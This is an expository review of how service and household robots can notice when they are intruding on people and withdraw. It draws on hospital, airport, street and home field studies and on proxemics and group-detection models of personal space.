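# Teaching robots to notice when they are intruding and to withdraw

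## What counts as intrusion by a robot

A robot intrudes when it interrupts, obstructs, crowds, watches or overhears people who would not want it to. Deference is the ability to avoid this by giving way to what people are doing without being told. Much of the research on this in human-robot interaction concerns robots in corridors, lobbies and streets, but private homes are next. Mielnik (2026) reported in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that the humanoid robot 1X NEO would reach American homes at the end of 2026, and that human operators would steer it at first because it could not yet work fully on its own.

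A small errand can show most of what makes it difficult to decide what counts as intrusion. Sam owns a household robot and asks it to fetch a phone charger from the study. The door is half closed, and Priya, who shares the home, is inside on a call with a client. The charger is on the desk next to her laptop.

### Interruption, presence and privacy

If the robot rolls in and asks Priya where the charger is, it interrupts her conversation, and afterwards she has to find her place in it again. In *Assistance Without Interruption*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) identify this effort of resuming, along with the extra mental load, as a weakness of robots that step into people's tasks to help.

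A robot can intrude without speaking, for example by stopping behind someone's chair, blocking the door or reaching across the desk in front of them. How close is too close depends partly on the distances people keep from one another and partly on what they are doing. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that must work out whether two people are talking to each other before it can pass politely between them.

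A robot can intrude on privacy silently and from a distance. From the doorway, its camera can capture the laptop screen and its microphone can pick up the client's voice, and Priya may never know. *For You, Not for Everyone* (2026), a paper on robot tutors, separates two concerns that bystanders raise: the robot may collect information about the people near it, and those people may learn something about the person it serves. Both could happen during Priya's call. The robot could repeat what it heard to Sam, and if it read out a message from Sam during the call, the client would hear it too. With a product like NEO, a remote operator may also be looking through the cameras, and Mielnik mentions the privacy doubts this raises.

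*Designing Robots for Families* (2026) reports a real case similar to Priya's. In a trial of a robot that reminded families of their routines, one parent worked from home with sensitive client information and made sure to put the robot into privacy mode during the day. Participants generally worried little about privacy, partly because the robot stayed within a preset area. But this parent had to notice the problem and remember the setting themselves.

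Fixing one kind of intrusion can leave another unchanged or make it worse. A robot that calls through the door interrupts Priya without seeing anything. If it instead waits silently in the corner of the room with its microphones on, it no longer interrupts her but does invade her privacy.

### Why safety and obedience are not enough

Francis and colleagues treat collision avoidance as a minimal requirement for a socially navigating robot. Under their definition, such a robot reaches its goal while adjusting its behaviour so that the people and robots around it are no worse off, and perhaps better off, for the encounter. The robot could pass Priya's chair with room to spare, lift the charger without touching the laptop, and leave, but still fall short of this definition because she is worse off when its arm crosses the picture in front of her client.

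Obedience does not help Priya either, because the robot was obeying a reasonable order from Sam and she had given it none. She is a bystander, a person whom the robot affects but who neither owns it nor gave it the task. If she called out "not now" and the robot left, it would be obeying her, but a deferential robot would have stayed out without being told.

Outdoors, nearly everyone a robot meets is in Priya's position. *to smile or not to smile*, a paper on pavement delivery robots, points out that most people around these robots deal with them without ever having opted in. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2023) filmed delivery robots in two English towns for *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* and concluded that the robots get through because people on the street work to accommodate them. One passer-by interrupted a journey to press the button at a pedestrian crossing for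 a robot. A record free of collisions and complaints may therefore mean only that other people went out of their way for the robot.

*The Social Context of Human-Robot Interactions* (Thompson, Candon and Vázquez, 2025) describes an office case similar to the one in the study. A robot guides a visitor to a room where two other people are working. Those two take no part in the interaction, but their attention is part of its social context because it might lead the robot and the visitor to lower their voices. The paper's definition covers only attributes that influence the interaction. For intrusion, the interaction's effect on bystanders also matters. The robot owes Priya consideration even if she never looks up and changes nothing about how it fetches the charger.

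The robot would break a social norm by going in. A social norm is a shared, usually unwritten expectation about how to behave in a given setting. For example, people knock at a half-closed door and do not walk into someone else's call. Sam mentioned neither rule, and perhaps did not know about the call. Francis and colleagues observe that norms often go unspoken. Thompson and colleagues class the norms of a place as soft constraints and safety as a hard one. This fits the charger case well, because the robot could interrupt Priya for a good enough reason, but no errand would justify running into her.

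In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) built 550 simulated scenes around this gap between the order and the norm. In each scene, a robot can reach an ordinary goal either by keeping an unstated norm or by breaking it. The eleven types of task include staying out of private rooms and not interrupting people. Three commercial models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) planned the robot's actions without any hint about norms. The most common outcome, in 779 of 1,650 trials, was that they reached the goal but broke the norm. The scenes are synthetic and short and leave out the noise of real sensors, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this would happen in Sam's home. But it suggests that completing an errand is not good evidence that a robot behaved well along the way.

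### From the doorway to the decision

Sam's request goes to a planner, the part of a robot's software that turns a goal and observations into a sequence of actions. Here the actions are to go to the study, find the charger, pick it up and come back. In some recent systems the planner is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text. Other software can give it the camera image and Sam's words, then turn its answer into movement.

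*LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) controls a simulated household robot in this way. The model receives a panoramic view from the robot, the residents' speech and a history of earlier days. It chooses among commands such as speaking, moving to a room, picking up an object, knocking on a door and stopping a command already in progress. The last two matter a good deal at Priya's door, because a robot that can neither knock nor stop moving partway can do little except go in or stay out.

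To choose well, the robot first has to sense the people present and what they are doing. Here the signs are a seated person, a headset, speech with pauses, and a door that someone has pushed most of the way shut. From these it has to judge both whether Priya can take an interruption now and whether the scene is private, and the two judgements can differ. She might welcome a distraction while on hold with the gas company. If she were reading a letter from her doctor, she might not mind a knock, but she would mind a camera at her shoulder. Checking for privacy can also intrude on it, since a robot that listens to find out whether a call is confidential has by then heard some of it.

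The robot also needs a rule for what a half-closed door means. Nobody has told it the rule for this home, and such a door may mean "knock" in one household and nothing in another. With even a tentative rule, the robot can choose whether to wait in the hall, knock, go back and ask Sam how urgent the charger is, or look for another charger in the bedroom. Zhang and colleagues formalize this choice. They represent a person's activity as a sequence of steps and give the robot a set of possible actions. The software scores pairs of steps and actions to decide jointly when to act and what to do. One possible action is "no operation", meaning that the robot stays idle, so doing nothing is scored like any other action. Their benchmark describes scenes in text, without camera images, so it tests this choice apart from the sensing that a real robot would need first.

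Sometimes the robot will notice the call only after entering the room. It then has to withdraw by stopping what it is doing, turning its sensors away, moving off or dropping the conversation it has started. It should not apologize loudly, because that would be a second interruption. Afterwards the robot should learn from the result, but this is hard because if Priya stayed silent, she may have been content or too busy to object.

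An error early in this sequence can make the later steps go wrong. If a robot mistakes Priya's call for her talking to herself, it might walk in even if it has learned every household rule.

### Intruding and holding back too much

Making a robot cautious to prevent intrusion can lead to over-deference, which is holding back or leaving when the robot is welcome or needed. For example, a robot that leaves every occupied room will never disturb Priya, but it also won't bring Sam the charger.

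An early receptionist robot at Carnegie Mellon University shows both errors in one machine. As Michalowski, Sabanovic and Simmons, in *A Spatial Model of Engagement for a Social Robot*, describe it, the robot sat in a booth near an entrance and used a laser scanner and a camera to sort people into four classes, from merely present to interacting. The researchers coded 12.51 hours of video and compared what the robot did with what people were doing. Of the time the robot spent greeting or interacting, 22.8% went to people who were not interacting with it. For 23.7% of the time that people were interacting with it, the robot showed no interactive behaviour. (Strictly, the robot had failed to recognise these people, and had not chosen to leave them in peace. A visitor standing at the desk could not have told the difference.)

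The unwanted greetings happened because the robot relied mainly on where people stood and ignored which way they were walking, so anyone who passed close to the booth could count as a likely visitor. The researchers reported informally that passers-by found the greetings somewhat disturbing, because answering was a burden and not answering felt rude. The camera had already cut the number of people greeted inappropriately by 69% compared with the laser alone, but over the same two weeks the share of people whom the robot correctly predicted would start typing to it rose only from 19% to 25%.

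Mobile robots have a similar problem. *Look Before You Leap* (2024) calls getting stuck behind a slow walker the "robot freezing problem" and proposes a planner that checks the hidden space ahead before overtaking. Francis and colleagues compare the general case to cars at a four-way junction, where everyone loses time if every driver holds back. They also mention a hospital robot bringing an emergency drug to a doctor, for which arriving matters more than politeness. Similarly, if Sam is asking for an inhaler instead of a charger, the robot should go in even during a call.

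Refusing can also be a way of holding back. In one scene that Kim and colleagues wrote, a young child mistakes a cup of wine for juice and asks the robot for it. The robot fails if it declines but leaves the cup within her reach, so it has to take the cup away.

A robot that never moved would do well on many norms, so a score for good manners means little on its own. Zhao and colleagues therefore report joint success, the share of trials in which the robot both reaches its goal and keeps the norm. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark penalises idleness more directly, because 95% of its episodes contain something useful for the robot to do. That proportion reflects how they designed the data, and a robot may well have far fewer chances to be useful during a real evening at home.

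The two errors also tend to affect different people. An intrusion disturbs Priya, while a robot that comes back empty-handed disappoints Sam. Sam bought the robot and will rate it, so a product tuned to its owner's satisfaction will probably err towards intruding.

### Civil inattention

People handle a version of this problem whenever they share a lift or a pavement. In *Behavior in Public Places* (1963), the sociologist Erving Goffman called their method civil inattention, which means acknowledging strangers and then leaving them alone. *On Doing Being a Stranger* (Hirschauer, 2005) describes how two pedestrians do this. Each gives the other a quick, open glance at a proper distance, both lower their eyes as they approach, and they look up again only at the moment of passing. Hirschauer treats leaving others alone as something people actively do, and he studies it in lifts, where strangers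 stay close for longer than the few seconds it takes to pass on a pavement and the effort becomes visible.

Sharon and Koops (2021), in *The ethics of inattention*, explain why the practice includes a glance. Staring treats a person as an object of scrutiny and ignoring them treats them as not worth noticing. For Goffman, both make the other a "non-person". A brief look avoids both and shows the other person that the restraint is deliberate. The person observed also contributes, for instance by speaking softly or holding up a newspaper as a shield. Priya's half-closed door arguably serves the same purpose. Sharon and Koops tie the practice to modern Western societies, so it is a poor candidate for a universal rule.

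*Robot Gaze During Autonomous Navigation and its Effect on Social Presence* (2023) tested something like the glance on a robot, which turned its gaze to a person for 0.2 or 0.53 seconds as it passed them in a hallway and then looked ahead again. When people look away, they mostly stop seeing what they were looking at. Sharon and Koops worry about technology that lets someone look away and still observe, such as a tram passenger who seems to be paying no attention while her phone photographs a stranger's face. A robot can do this even more easily. The simulated robot of Kim and colleagues has a panoramic view, so turning its head away from Priya's screen might reassure her even though it could still see the screen.

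## What happened when service robots entered occupied places

Delivery and cleaning robots have worked among people since at least 2008 without anything like civil inattention. Researchers and reporters followed them through hospitals, an airport, streets and shops, mostly watching, filming and interviewing people. They seldom counted anything, so their accounts show how a robot came to be unwelcome better than how often it happened.

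### The same robot on two kinds of ward

*Robots in organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) describes fieldwork at a hospital where several units used the same delivery robot, Aethon's TUG, a box on wheels that travelled through corridors and lifts on its own and announced its arrival aloud. Staff on the post-partum units, which look after women who have just given birth, worked the robot into their day, while staff on the medical units resisted it. Mutlu and Forlizzi traced the difference to the patients, whose needs shaped the pace of work, the goals of the staff and the use of the corridors.

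On the medical units, people had little tolerance for interruptions and felt that the robot caused them more trouble than benefit. Heavy traffic and clutter in its path also caused breakdowns. *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care*, a review that summarizes the study, adds that the robot collided with staff, patients and visitors. The ward was noisy and stressful, the nurses had a special relationship with their patients, and the deliveries distracted them. Some nurses attacked the robot verbally and physically.

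The robot's effect on staff depended a good deal on who was free when it came. Boinot points out in *A robot as a co-worker?* that the post-natal unit had a maintenance worker who did not have to move patients and was always there to load linen. Emergencies were also rarer on that unit and staff juggled fewer tasks, so they could plan for a delivery. On the medical units, the robot was more likely to reach someone who was busy with something else.

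*How do people react to a robot colleague?*, a blog post about the study, quotes a member of the nursing staff who was on the phone while TUG kept announcing itself. The nurse told it to shut up and threatened to kick it in the camera. Some colleagues did kick it. Another worker, who would stand aside for patients, found it insulting that the robot "just barrels right on". Staff on the post-natal ward worked with the same robot on the same settings, and one of them called it "my buddy". These quotations are second-hand, but they agree with the published findings. The specific complaint was that the robot could not tell whether it was a good time to speak.

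Forlizzi offered another explanation in Scienceline's *Artificial Emotional Intelligence* (2013), saying that caregivers on a cancer ward kicked and cursed a transport robot because they projected the stress of their surroundings onto it. Stress probably did shorten tempers, but the nurse on the phone would have had reason to complain even on a calm day, because the robot was talking over the call.

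Nurses on both kinds of unit disliked it when the robot stood still in a corridor for several minutes, because it could be in the way during an emergency. The nursing review also covers an intensive care unit where a medication delivery robot left nurses with extra tasks. Its breakdowns led to delays and further deliveries, and the nurses became less willing to accept it.

*New colleague or gimmick hurdle?*, a review of 40 studies of robots in hospitals, found seven that described the robot as an obstacle to routines and workflow. One of the 40 reported that pharmacy staff were frustrated at constantly rearranging their routines around the robots' limitations. Seven in 40 is not a failure rate, because the reviewers counted what each study reported, and the researchers in some of the other 33 may never have asked about interruptions.

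### Newer hospital robots

Moxi, a more recent robot than TUG, is made by the American company Diligent Robotics. It has an arm for opening doors and pressing lift buttons, LED eyes meant to look friendly, and software that is supposed to adapt to each hospital. It stands five feet tall and weighs about 300 pounds. MultiCare, a system of 13 hospitals in Washington state, introduced Moxi in 2023 and at the peak had 14 of the robots in five hospitals.

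In Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?*, nurses at two of those hospitals gave their own accounts of Moxi. At Good Samaritan, it lost its way in the corridors, called for help at the lift buttons and spun in circles if something blocked its charging spot. At Tacoma General, it rolled into a lift after a nurse and wedged her into a corner. She could not get out until the robot did, so she rode up to its floor and then back down to her own.

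The nurses responded mainly by no longer relying on Moxi. An intensive care nurse at Good Samaritan said she and her colleagues would not give it blood samples, because samples that reached the lab too late would have to be thrown away. Another nurse said they used it most often to send candy to other floors. They also dressed it in a wig. Good Samaritan gave up the robot in July 2024. Tacoma General did the same in August 2025, when managers wrote that staff had not used it extensively.

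*Saying goodbye to Moxi, the AI-powered robot* (Nodell, 2026) reports that, in a mock obituary, the nurses' union said its members found the robots annoying and often in the way, and that the robots needed an escort between floors. The union is not a neutral witness, because Moxi arrived at Good Samaritan during contract negotiations in which nurses were asking for extra staff to cover their breaks. One nurse said the purchase implied that robots were worth spending money on and nurses were not. This makes the nurses' objections to how Moxi behaved hard to separate from their objections to what it cost. The head of Diligent Robotics replied that MultiCare was an early partner whose hospitals had helped the company improve how the robot uses lifts.

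The same model got a warm reception at Odessa Regional Medical Center in Texas. One staff member told NBC Palm Springs' *Robot Nurses Are Now on the Job at a Texas Hospital* (2026) that Moxi was a tool that would leave more time for patients, and that its heart-shaped eyes were the cutest thing ever. The report describes the robots as new, so some of that enthusiasm may be novelty. Proof News asked 14 hospitals that had used Moxi whether they still did. Five said yes and the rest did not answer, so it is unclear whether Tacoma's or Odessa's experience is more typical.

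Transport robots at St. Olavs hospital in Norway also ride the lifts, "much to the annoyance of hospital staff", according to Norwegian SciTech News' *An automated box on wheels*. Lifts are hard to share with a robot because people are often waiting for them, they hold only a few people, and nobody inside can step out of the way.

In the calmest of the hospital studies, Warmbein, Sehn and colleagues (2025) spent seven months on a nuclear medicine ward in Munich. They introduced a smartphone app for patients' requests and then JEEVES, a robot that was originally a moving minibar for hotels. JEEVES brought water, towels, cool packs and toothbrushes to patients, who had to stay isolated in their rooms for 48 hours after treatment. A researcher shadowed nurses on six shifts in each observation period and recorded every walk they made. Nurses and service staff also filled in 172 questionnaires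 about their shifts.

The technology had no direct effect on stress or walking distances. The typical rating for interruptions stayed low throughout the study, between 2 and 6 on a 20-point scale. Nurses felt more interrupted in the periods when they walked more. The questionnaire covered interruptions of every sort, so it cannot show how many the robot caused or prevented. The app and the robot also arrived too close together to separate their effects.

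The ward was also an easy one for a robot. The patients were stable, treatments followed a schedule, and there were few visitors and very few emergency transports. The robot kept to one corridor because fire doors blocked the way to the other, and the manufacturer's operators stood by on the ward, though in the last month only for emergencies. In these respects the ward was more like the post-partum units of the 2008 study than the medical ones. The absence of trouble was therefore predictable, and it is little evidence of how a robot would do in an emergency department.

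A robot can also arrive at a bad time because of a decision by software elsewhere. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, note that a delivery robot still needs people to load it, receive the goods and sometimes clean it. They built a simulation that replays 33,079 transport requests from a hospital in Freiburg. For each request, dispatch software chooses between a human porter and one of two robots.

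When the software was set to keep deliveries on time, 46% of the robots' trips began when no porter was free, compared with 18% when it sent robots at random. This is probably because the robots are slower than people, so sending one helps mainly when the porters are busy, and they are then too busy to load it. A simple extra rule, which sent a robot only if idle workers could serve it, halved the demands on staff and even reduced lateness slightly, mostly because fewer robots went out.

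The results come from a simulation in which workers answer every call. Siwek and Świetlicka also had to assume the types of task, the staffing and the robots' speed. The model can't show how a nurse would feel about the forty-sixth call, but it suggests that improving the robot's behavior at the bedside would not be enough if the dispatcher kept sending it at the busiest moments.

### A queue at an airport café

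Most people in an airport meet a robot only once, so they have no chance to get used to it. For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed two floor-cleaning robots, one chest-high and one hip-high, at a large European airport during normal daytime hours. From six hours of video, they picked out 40 incidents and transcribed 22 short clips moment by moment. The robots mostly avoided collisions but disturbed people in other ways, as a clip from a café shows.

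Three people are queuing at the counter, a man in front and two women behind him. The robot turns towards the counter and heads for the small gap between the man and the first woman. They see it coming, and the man steps forward and the women move back to open a path. The robot stops and wiggles slightly while all three stare at it. After a second or two the first woman moves again to widen the gap, but the robot still does not go through. Its steering wheel spins fully right, then fully left. Finally it turns left and goes round the queue, and the woman at the back has to get out of its way.

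A person walking past would have seen that these people were waiting for service and gone round them from the start. The robot steered for the gap as if it were free floor, although it led only to the counter. When the people made room, the robot neither used the space nor showed that it wasn't going to, so their courtesy prolonged the encounter. The three may have been strangers, grouped only by their order in the queue, and software that looks for friends or families walking side by side could miss such a group.

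The robots failed to recognise other connections too. Outside a busy toilet, a couple stood with their bags on the floor beside them. The robot drove between the couple and the bags, and they had to snatch the bags out of its path and step back. It then stopped in front of the toilet door, where people wait for companions inside. It had been passing back and forth there, about a metre from the doors.

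In another clip the robot stops in front of two separate parties walking close together, a couple and a mother with her child. Nobody can tell whether it is giving way. After a few seconds they start to walk round it, one pair on each side, but just then the robot sets off again towards the mother and child, and she has to pull the child along to get past in time. The robot created the obstruction by stopping to be safe. Brown and colleagues point out that if it had kept moving, it would probably have been clear of everyone before they reached it.

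The staff made up for the robots' limitations. When a plane arrived at a gate that had been empty moments earlier, one robot got stuck in the stream of passengers and the cleaning supervisor had to drive it away by hand. The cleaners preferred to run the robots at night, when the gates were quieter. They also swept under the benches, went over some floors again, and took control when a robot got too close to people.

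Brown and colleagues chose clips that show these problems, and they note that the robots moved without trouble for much of the time. Nobody had designed the robots to deal with queues or couples. The delays lasted seconds, and some passengers looked amused. The researchers interviewed cleaning staff but not passengers, so they had to infer what passengers felt from their stares and sidesteps. They argue that these small frustrations add up and would matter more if there were many more robots. That is plausible, but six hours of video from one airport is not enough to show it.

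### Pavements, shops and an office

Outdoor delivery robots require more from passers-by. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent more than 120 hours over two weeks walking alongside delivery robots in two districts of Seoul. They also interviewed people from 15 businesses and more than 30 others who regularly shared the street with the robots, such as couriers and sanitation workers.

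Pedestrians typically stepped aside, slowed down or changed direction, while the robot kept to its course. Cheon and Shin call this "robot privilege". If somebody stood in the way, the robot honked or played a voice message asking to pass, but it quietly went round dogs, signs and boxes. One robot honked repeatedly at a person handing out leaflets and looking at a phone, yet it silently went round a barking dog.

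The robots in Seoul were able to give way, but they were designed to signal for people to move instead, because people can understand a signal and respond. The Seoul case differs from the café queue, where the robot apparently did not recognise what it was disturbing.

People's reactions to the robots varied with the place and time of day. In the business district, office workers hurrying along with their eyes on their phones noticed the knee-high robots late and had to stop abruptly. In the slower, more residential district, families and older people were curious about the robots, and some blocked them for fun. An office worker who ignored a robot at noon might pat it on the way back from lunch.

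People who worked on the street learned the robots' habits. One delivery driver, who knew that two robots came past together at lunchtime, moved a cart aside for them. Several workers called the robots *giteukhada*, a Korean word roughly meaning "admirable" that older people use to praise a child for finishing an errand. Meeting the robots every day had evidently not made these workers resentful.

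Shop staff had more to complain about. A human courier walks in and picks up the order, but with a robot the café owner had to carry the food outside and load it. If staff were slow to open the lid, the app beeped and then the platform phoned them. One worker who was alone at the counter described nonstop vibrating and flashing. The robot therefore interrupted staff even though it stayed on the pavement. In response, some owners refused robot orders during the busiest hours.

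The robots were less independent than they looked, because operators in ordinary clothes followed them through the streets and stepped in when something went wrong. Without the operators, the encounters might well have been worse. The observations match what Pelikan and colleagues saw in two English towns, but they are field notes rather than counts, so they can't show what share of pedestrians gave way or how many minded. The receptionist robot at Carnegie Mellon is still a more useful source of figures, although it was fixed in a booth.

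*Towards Considerate Embodied AI* (2026), a study in which members of the public helped to design healthcare robots, quotes an artist who felt an "instant dislike" of a campus robot that had blocked a narrow pavement and forced the artist onto the grass. The artist also said that emergency department aisles narrow when the department is busy and trolleys line the halls. A robot that fits down a corridor in the morning may therefore block it by evening, even if it drives the same way.

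Evidence from shops is thin. In *Why We Love Some Robots and Hate Others*, Darling (2022) describes watching Marty, a 1.9-metre-tall robot that roamed a grocery store's aisles, looking for spills and paging employees to clean them up. Customers did not like it, despite its googly eyes and friendly name, though this is an informal observation from one store. They may have seen little benefit from having a large machine in the aisle, since it worked for the store. Staff on the medical units had made a similar complaint about TUG.

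Office workers responded quite differently to a robot that brought them snacks. *Ripple Effects of an Embedded Social Agent* (Lee, Kiesler and colleagues, 2012) describes a delivery service that ran in an office for four months, with each employee able to use it for two. People built the robot's visits into their routines. They became polite to it and protective of it, and some were even jealous. A snack delivery still interrupts people, but it is hardly an intrusion if they were looking forward to it.

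### Homes

At home, people can sometimes avoid a robot, such as a vacuum, by running it when everyone is out, which is not possible on a ward. In *Designing Robots for Families*, the preset area and privacy mode gave households similar protection.

Such arrangements will work less often for a humanoid that fetches and carries, since much of its work comes up while people are at home. If NEO reaches American homes at the end of 2026, as Mielnik reported, nobody will yet have lived with it long enough to say when it gets in the way. The hospital studies allow a rough guess. Sam and Priya may be as relaxed about the robot on a Sunday afternoon as people in a post-partum unit, and as impatient with it on a weekday morning as people in a medical unit. They also have no cleaning supervisor to drive the robot away. A remote operator could do some of that, but would have to watch through the robot's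 cameras.

### Who makes room for the robot

People did most of the adapting in these studies, but some had more ways to adapt than others. Staff who meet a robot every day can learn its timetable, change its hours, give it only unimportant jobs or persuade managers to get rid of it, while a passenger in a queue can only step aside. Few passengers will report the problem, so a company that uses customer feedback to improve its robots will hear from the airport but seldom from passengers.

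These workarounds also make a robot seem to perform better than it does. At the café, the robot's own record might show an obstacle, a pause and a new route, with no collision, but it would not show that three people had moved for it, two of them twice.

Robots were welcomed in some wards and districts and resented in others, and their reception also differed between noon and one o'clock, so a single politeness setting is unlikely to suit everyone. The cause of these differences is less clear. People who welcomed a robot usually had more time, knew when to expect it and got something from it, but these conditions tended to occur together and none of the studies separated them. On the post-partum units, for example, staff might have welcomed even a robot that came without warning because they had time, or the robot's predictability might have mattered more than their workload. The answer matters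 to designers because making a robot more predictable is much easier than making a ward less busy.

Most of this evidence comes from very few places. The ward comparison comes from one hospital, the airport clips from one airport, the complaints about Moxi from two hospitals in one system, and the Seoul findings from two districts over two weeks. The age of the evidence also matters more for some findings than for others. Better navigation should reduce collisions and stop robots from getting lost between floors. It would not have helped the nurse on the phone, because TUG had reached the right place at the wrong time. A robot that could recognise a phone call might have waited, so the ward comparison would be worth repeating with one.

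## How much space people claim around their bodies and activities

The airport robots that misread a café queue mostly avoided touching anyone but still got in the way. To avoid this, a robot needs a map of the floor space that people treat as theirs, including some of the space between people or between a person and an object. Most of the numbers for such a map come from proxemics, the study of how people use distance and orientation towards one another.

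### From Hall's zones to robots

In *The Hidden Dimension* (1966), Edward T. Hall described four zones around a person. *A Review on Human–Robot Proxemics* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and Jayasekara, 2022) gives the limits of these zones in metres. Intimate distance, for embracing or whispering, extends to 0.46 m; personal distance, for friends and family, to 1.2 m; and social distance, for acquaintances, to 3.7 m. Public distance, for speeches, is anything beyond that. Hall estimated the distances by eye, using arm's lengths and how near people must be to touch or threaten each other, so the limits are not precise to the centimetre.

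People do not always extend these zones to machines. In *Exploratory studies on social spaces between humans and a mechanical-looking robot* (Walters, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2006), people walked up to a robot and then the robot approached them. A small majority preferred a distance in the personal zone, but a large minority came significantly closer, possibly because they did not see the robot as a social being.

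In later trials by the same group, the average comfortable distance was 57 cm, measured to the robot's trunk and ignoring its arms. The group used these results to write a calculation that a robot can do before it approaches someone. The robot starts with 57 cm, adds 3 cm if it looks humanoid, then subtracts 7 cm if it is handing something over or adds 4 cm if it is only passing. A humanoid robot handing something over would therefore keep 53 cm away. If the robot lacks a fact about the person, it assumes whichever value keeps it further away, because people will probably take too large a gap as respect.

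This sum is easy to inspect and correct, but it treats the factors as independent, and the group's own data suggested that some are not. The adjustments are also small compared with the differences between people.

Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020), in *How much distance do humans keep toward robots?*, combined the results of experiments of this kind in a meta-analysis. The original papers did not always report enough for this, so they obtained some of the information by email and estimated some of it from figures and text, according to a note to their published data.

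Samarakoon and colleagues tabulate average distances that vary widely between studies. Adults with a year's experience of robots let one come within 0.25 m. People passing a robot in a corridor kept 1.1 m away, and children in another study kept 1.75 m away. The studies used different robots, tasks and methods, so they did not all measure the same quantity, but the variation still makes it hard to defend a single radius for all robots and all people.

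### Giving space a cost

A robot could treat personal space as a wall, but then one person standing in a corridor would close it. Planners usually give each spot on the map a social cost instead, which is high near a person and falls with distance. A common choice is a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve that reaches further ahead of the person than to the side:

cost = exp(−(x²/2σx² + y²/2σy²))

Here x is the distance ahead of the person and y the distance to the side. The two σ values set how quickly the cost falls in each direction. Suppose, for illustration, that σx is 1.2 m and σy is 0.6 m. At 1.2 m straight ahead, the exponent is −1.44/2.88, or −0.5, and the cost is 0.61. At 1.2 m directly to the side, the exponent is −1.44/0.72, or −2, and the cost is 0.14. A separate σ for the space behind the person makes the cost fall at different rates in front and behind. Rachel Kirby's version, which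 *Learning Human–Robot Proxemics Models from Experimental Data* (2025) uses as a baseline, has different values for the front, the sides and the rear.

The planner then adds the social cost to the length of each possible path:

total = length + w × (social cost summed along the path)

Suppose a straight 6 m path crosses 1.2 m in front of someone at its midpoint, and the social cost along it sums to 0.91. A path that bends out to 2.4 m in front of the person is 6.46 m long, but its social cost sums to 0.30. If the weight w on social cost is 1, the totals are 6.91 and 6.76, so the robot takes the detour. If w is 0.5, the totals are 6.46 and 6.61, so the robot goes straight.

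The weight therefore sets how many metres of detour a person's comfort is worth, and experiments on comfortable distance do not provide it. A robot with a low weight intrudes, while one with a very high weight takes absurd detours to avoid people who would not have minded. The right weight also depends on the errand. A robot bringing Sam an inhaler should be willing to cause much more discomfort than one bringing a charger.

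Researchers disagree about the shape of personal space. *Advancing a taxonomy for proxemics in robot social navigation* (Nahum, Edan and Oron-Gilad, 2025) describes four candidates: a circle, an egg with more room in front, an ellipse, and a lopsided shape with less room on the side of the dominant hand. Some experiments found that people want more space in front of them, where they move and make eye contact, but another found that they want more behind them, where they cannot see. A robot designed to leave more room in front than behind therefore relies on a disputed finding. In the experiment reported in *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human when Passed by a Robot*, two kinds of robot passed people on different sides and at different distances. Comfort rose with distance, but the comfortable area was not a circle.

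### The space between people in a group

Costs around individuals give some protection to the space between people in conversation. If two people face each other 2 m apart, the midpoint is 1 m in front of each. With the values above, each person adds 0.71 to the cost there, for a total of 1.41. If they stand 3.6 m apart, the total at the midpoint falls to 0.65, and a planner may well send the robot between them. To respect a widely spaced group, the robot has to recognise that the people are together.

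Most group detectors are based on a sociological idea, Adam Kendon's F-formation, short for "facing formation". *F-Formation Detection* (Setti, Russell and colleagues, 2015) quotes Kendon's definition, in which two or more people arrange themselves to have "equal, direct, and exclusive access" to the space between them. The empty space they face is the o-space. Around it is the p-space, a belt that holds their bodies and some of their belongings, and beyond that is the r-space, which they watch. Two people can stand face to face, side by side or at a right angle, and larger groups often form a circle. By this account, the couple at the airport had a claim to the floor under the bags beside them.

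Setti and colleagues find these groups from each person's position and head direction. Their software marks a point a fixed distance ahead of each person, roughly where that person's attention falls, and groups people whose points lie close together. If two people stand 1.5 m apart and the fixed distance is 0.75 m, their points coincide when they face each other and are 3 m apart when they face away.

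The software looks for the grouping with the lowest total error, which is the sum of the squared distances from each person's point to the centre of their group, plus a fixed penalty for each group. Without that penalty, the lowest total would always come from putting each person in a separate group. The software starts with that grouping, then alternates between reassigning people and moving the centres until the total stops falling. It also adds a penalty when someone stands between a person and the centre of their group.

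On five datasets with more than 2,000 formations, this method outperformed the others that Setti and colleagues tested. But several of the datasets came from cameras above the crowd or high in the corners of a room. A robot sees a group from within the crowd, where the nearest person may hide the others. *Detecting socially interacting groups using f-formation* (2021) calls this a major problem. The direction a person faces is also hard to detect. Feet show it more reliably than shoulders or heads, but cameras seldom see them, so the software relies on heads.

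Once the robot has found a group, it can penalize or forbid paths through the o-space. It can also combine the penalties around each member, as in *Learning Human–Robot Proxemics Models from Experimental Data*, which derived them from the paths people took around real conversations. In simulation, the robot drove around a group of three when its map included these penalties, but went through the middle when it treated the people only as obstacles. Ten people who watched videos of the simulation generally rated the robot well, but they were watching from outside the group and might have been less relaxed inside it.

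Queues and audiences have different shapes from conversations. *Where Should I Join?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that picks a place for a robot to join any of the three. In a queue, the robot must stand behind the last person. In a conversation, it takes a place around the shared centre, and in an audience it must stay behind the front row and not block anyone's view. The system is designed for joining groups, but a passing robot could use the same information to keep out of their space.

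On 42 scenes, 90% of the system's chosen positions and headings met these rules. The best general-purpose model tested, GPT-5.5 with worked examples, reached 60%. GPT-5.5 chose a valid heading 91% of the time but a valid position only 61% of the time, so it had more trouble with distances on the floor than with the direction of the group's attention. On a real four-legged robot, the system succeeded in 18 of 20 trials.

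The software's failures included a queue in which one customer stood at twice the usual spacing. It proposes groups partly by distance, so it can miss someone standing that far away. The test was also easier than deferring to people in one respect, because the robot received an instruction, such as "join the queue at the coffee stall", that specified which group to look for. A cleaning robot crossing the café would have to notice the queue without being asked.

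### The space an activity needs

A person can also claim space when alone. Suppose Sam is watching television from 3 m away and the robot crosses half a metre in front of the screen. The robot is then 2.5 m ahead of Sam, where the social cost is only 0.11. Passing 1.2 m to Sam's side has a higher social cost, even though it wouldn't block the picture as crossing in front of the screen does.

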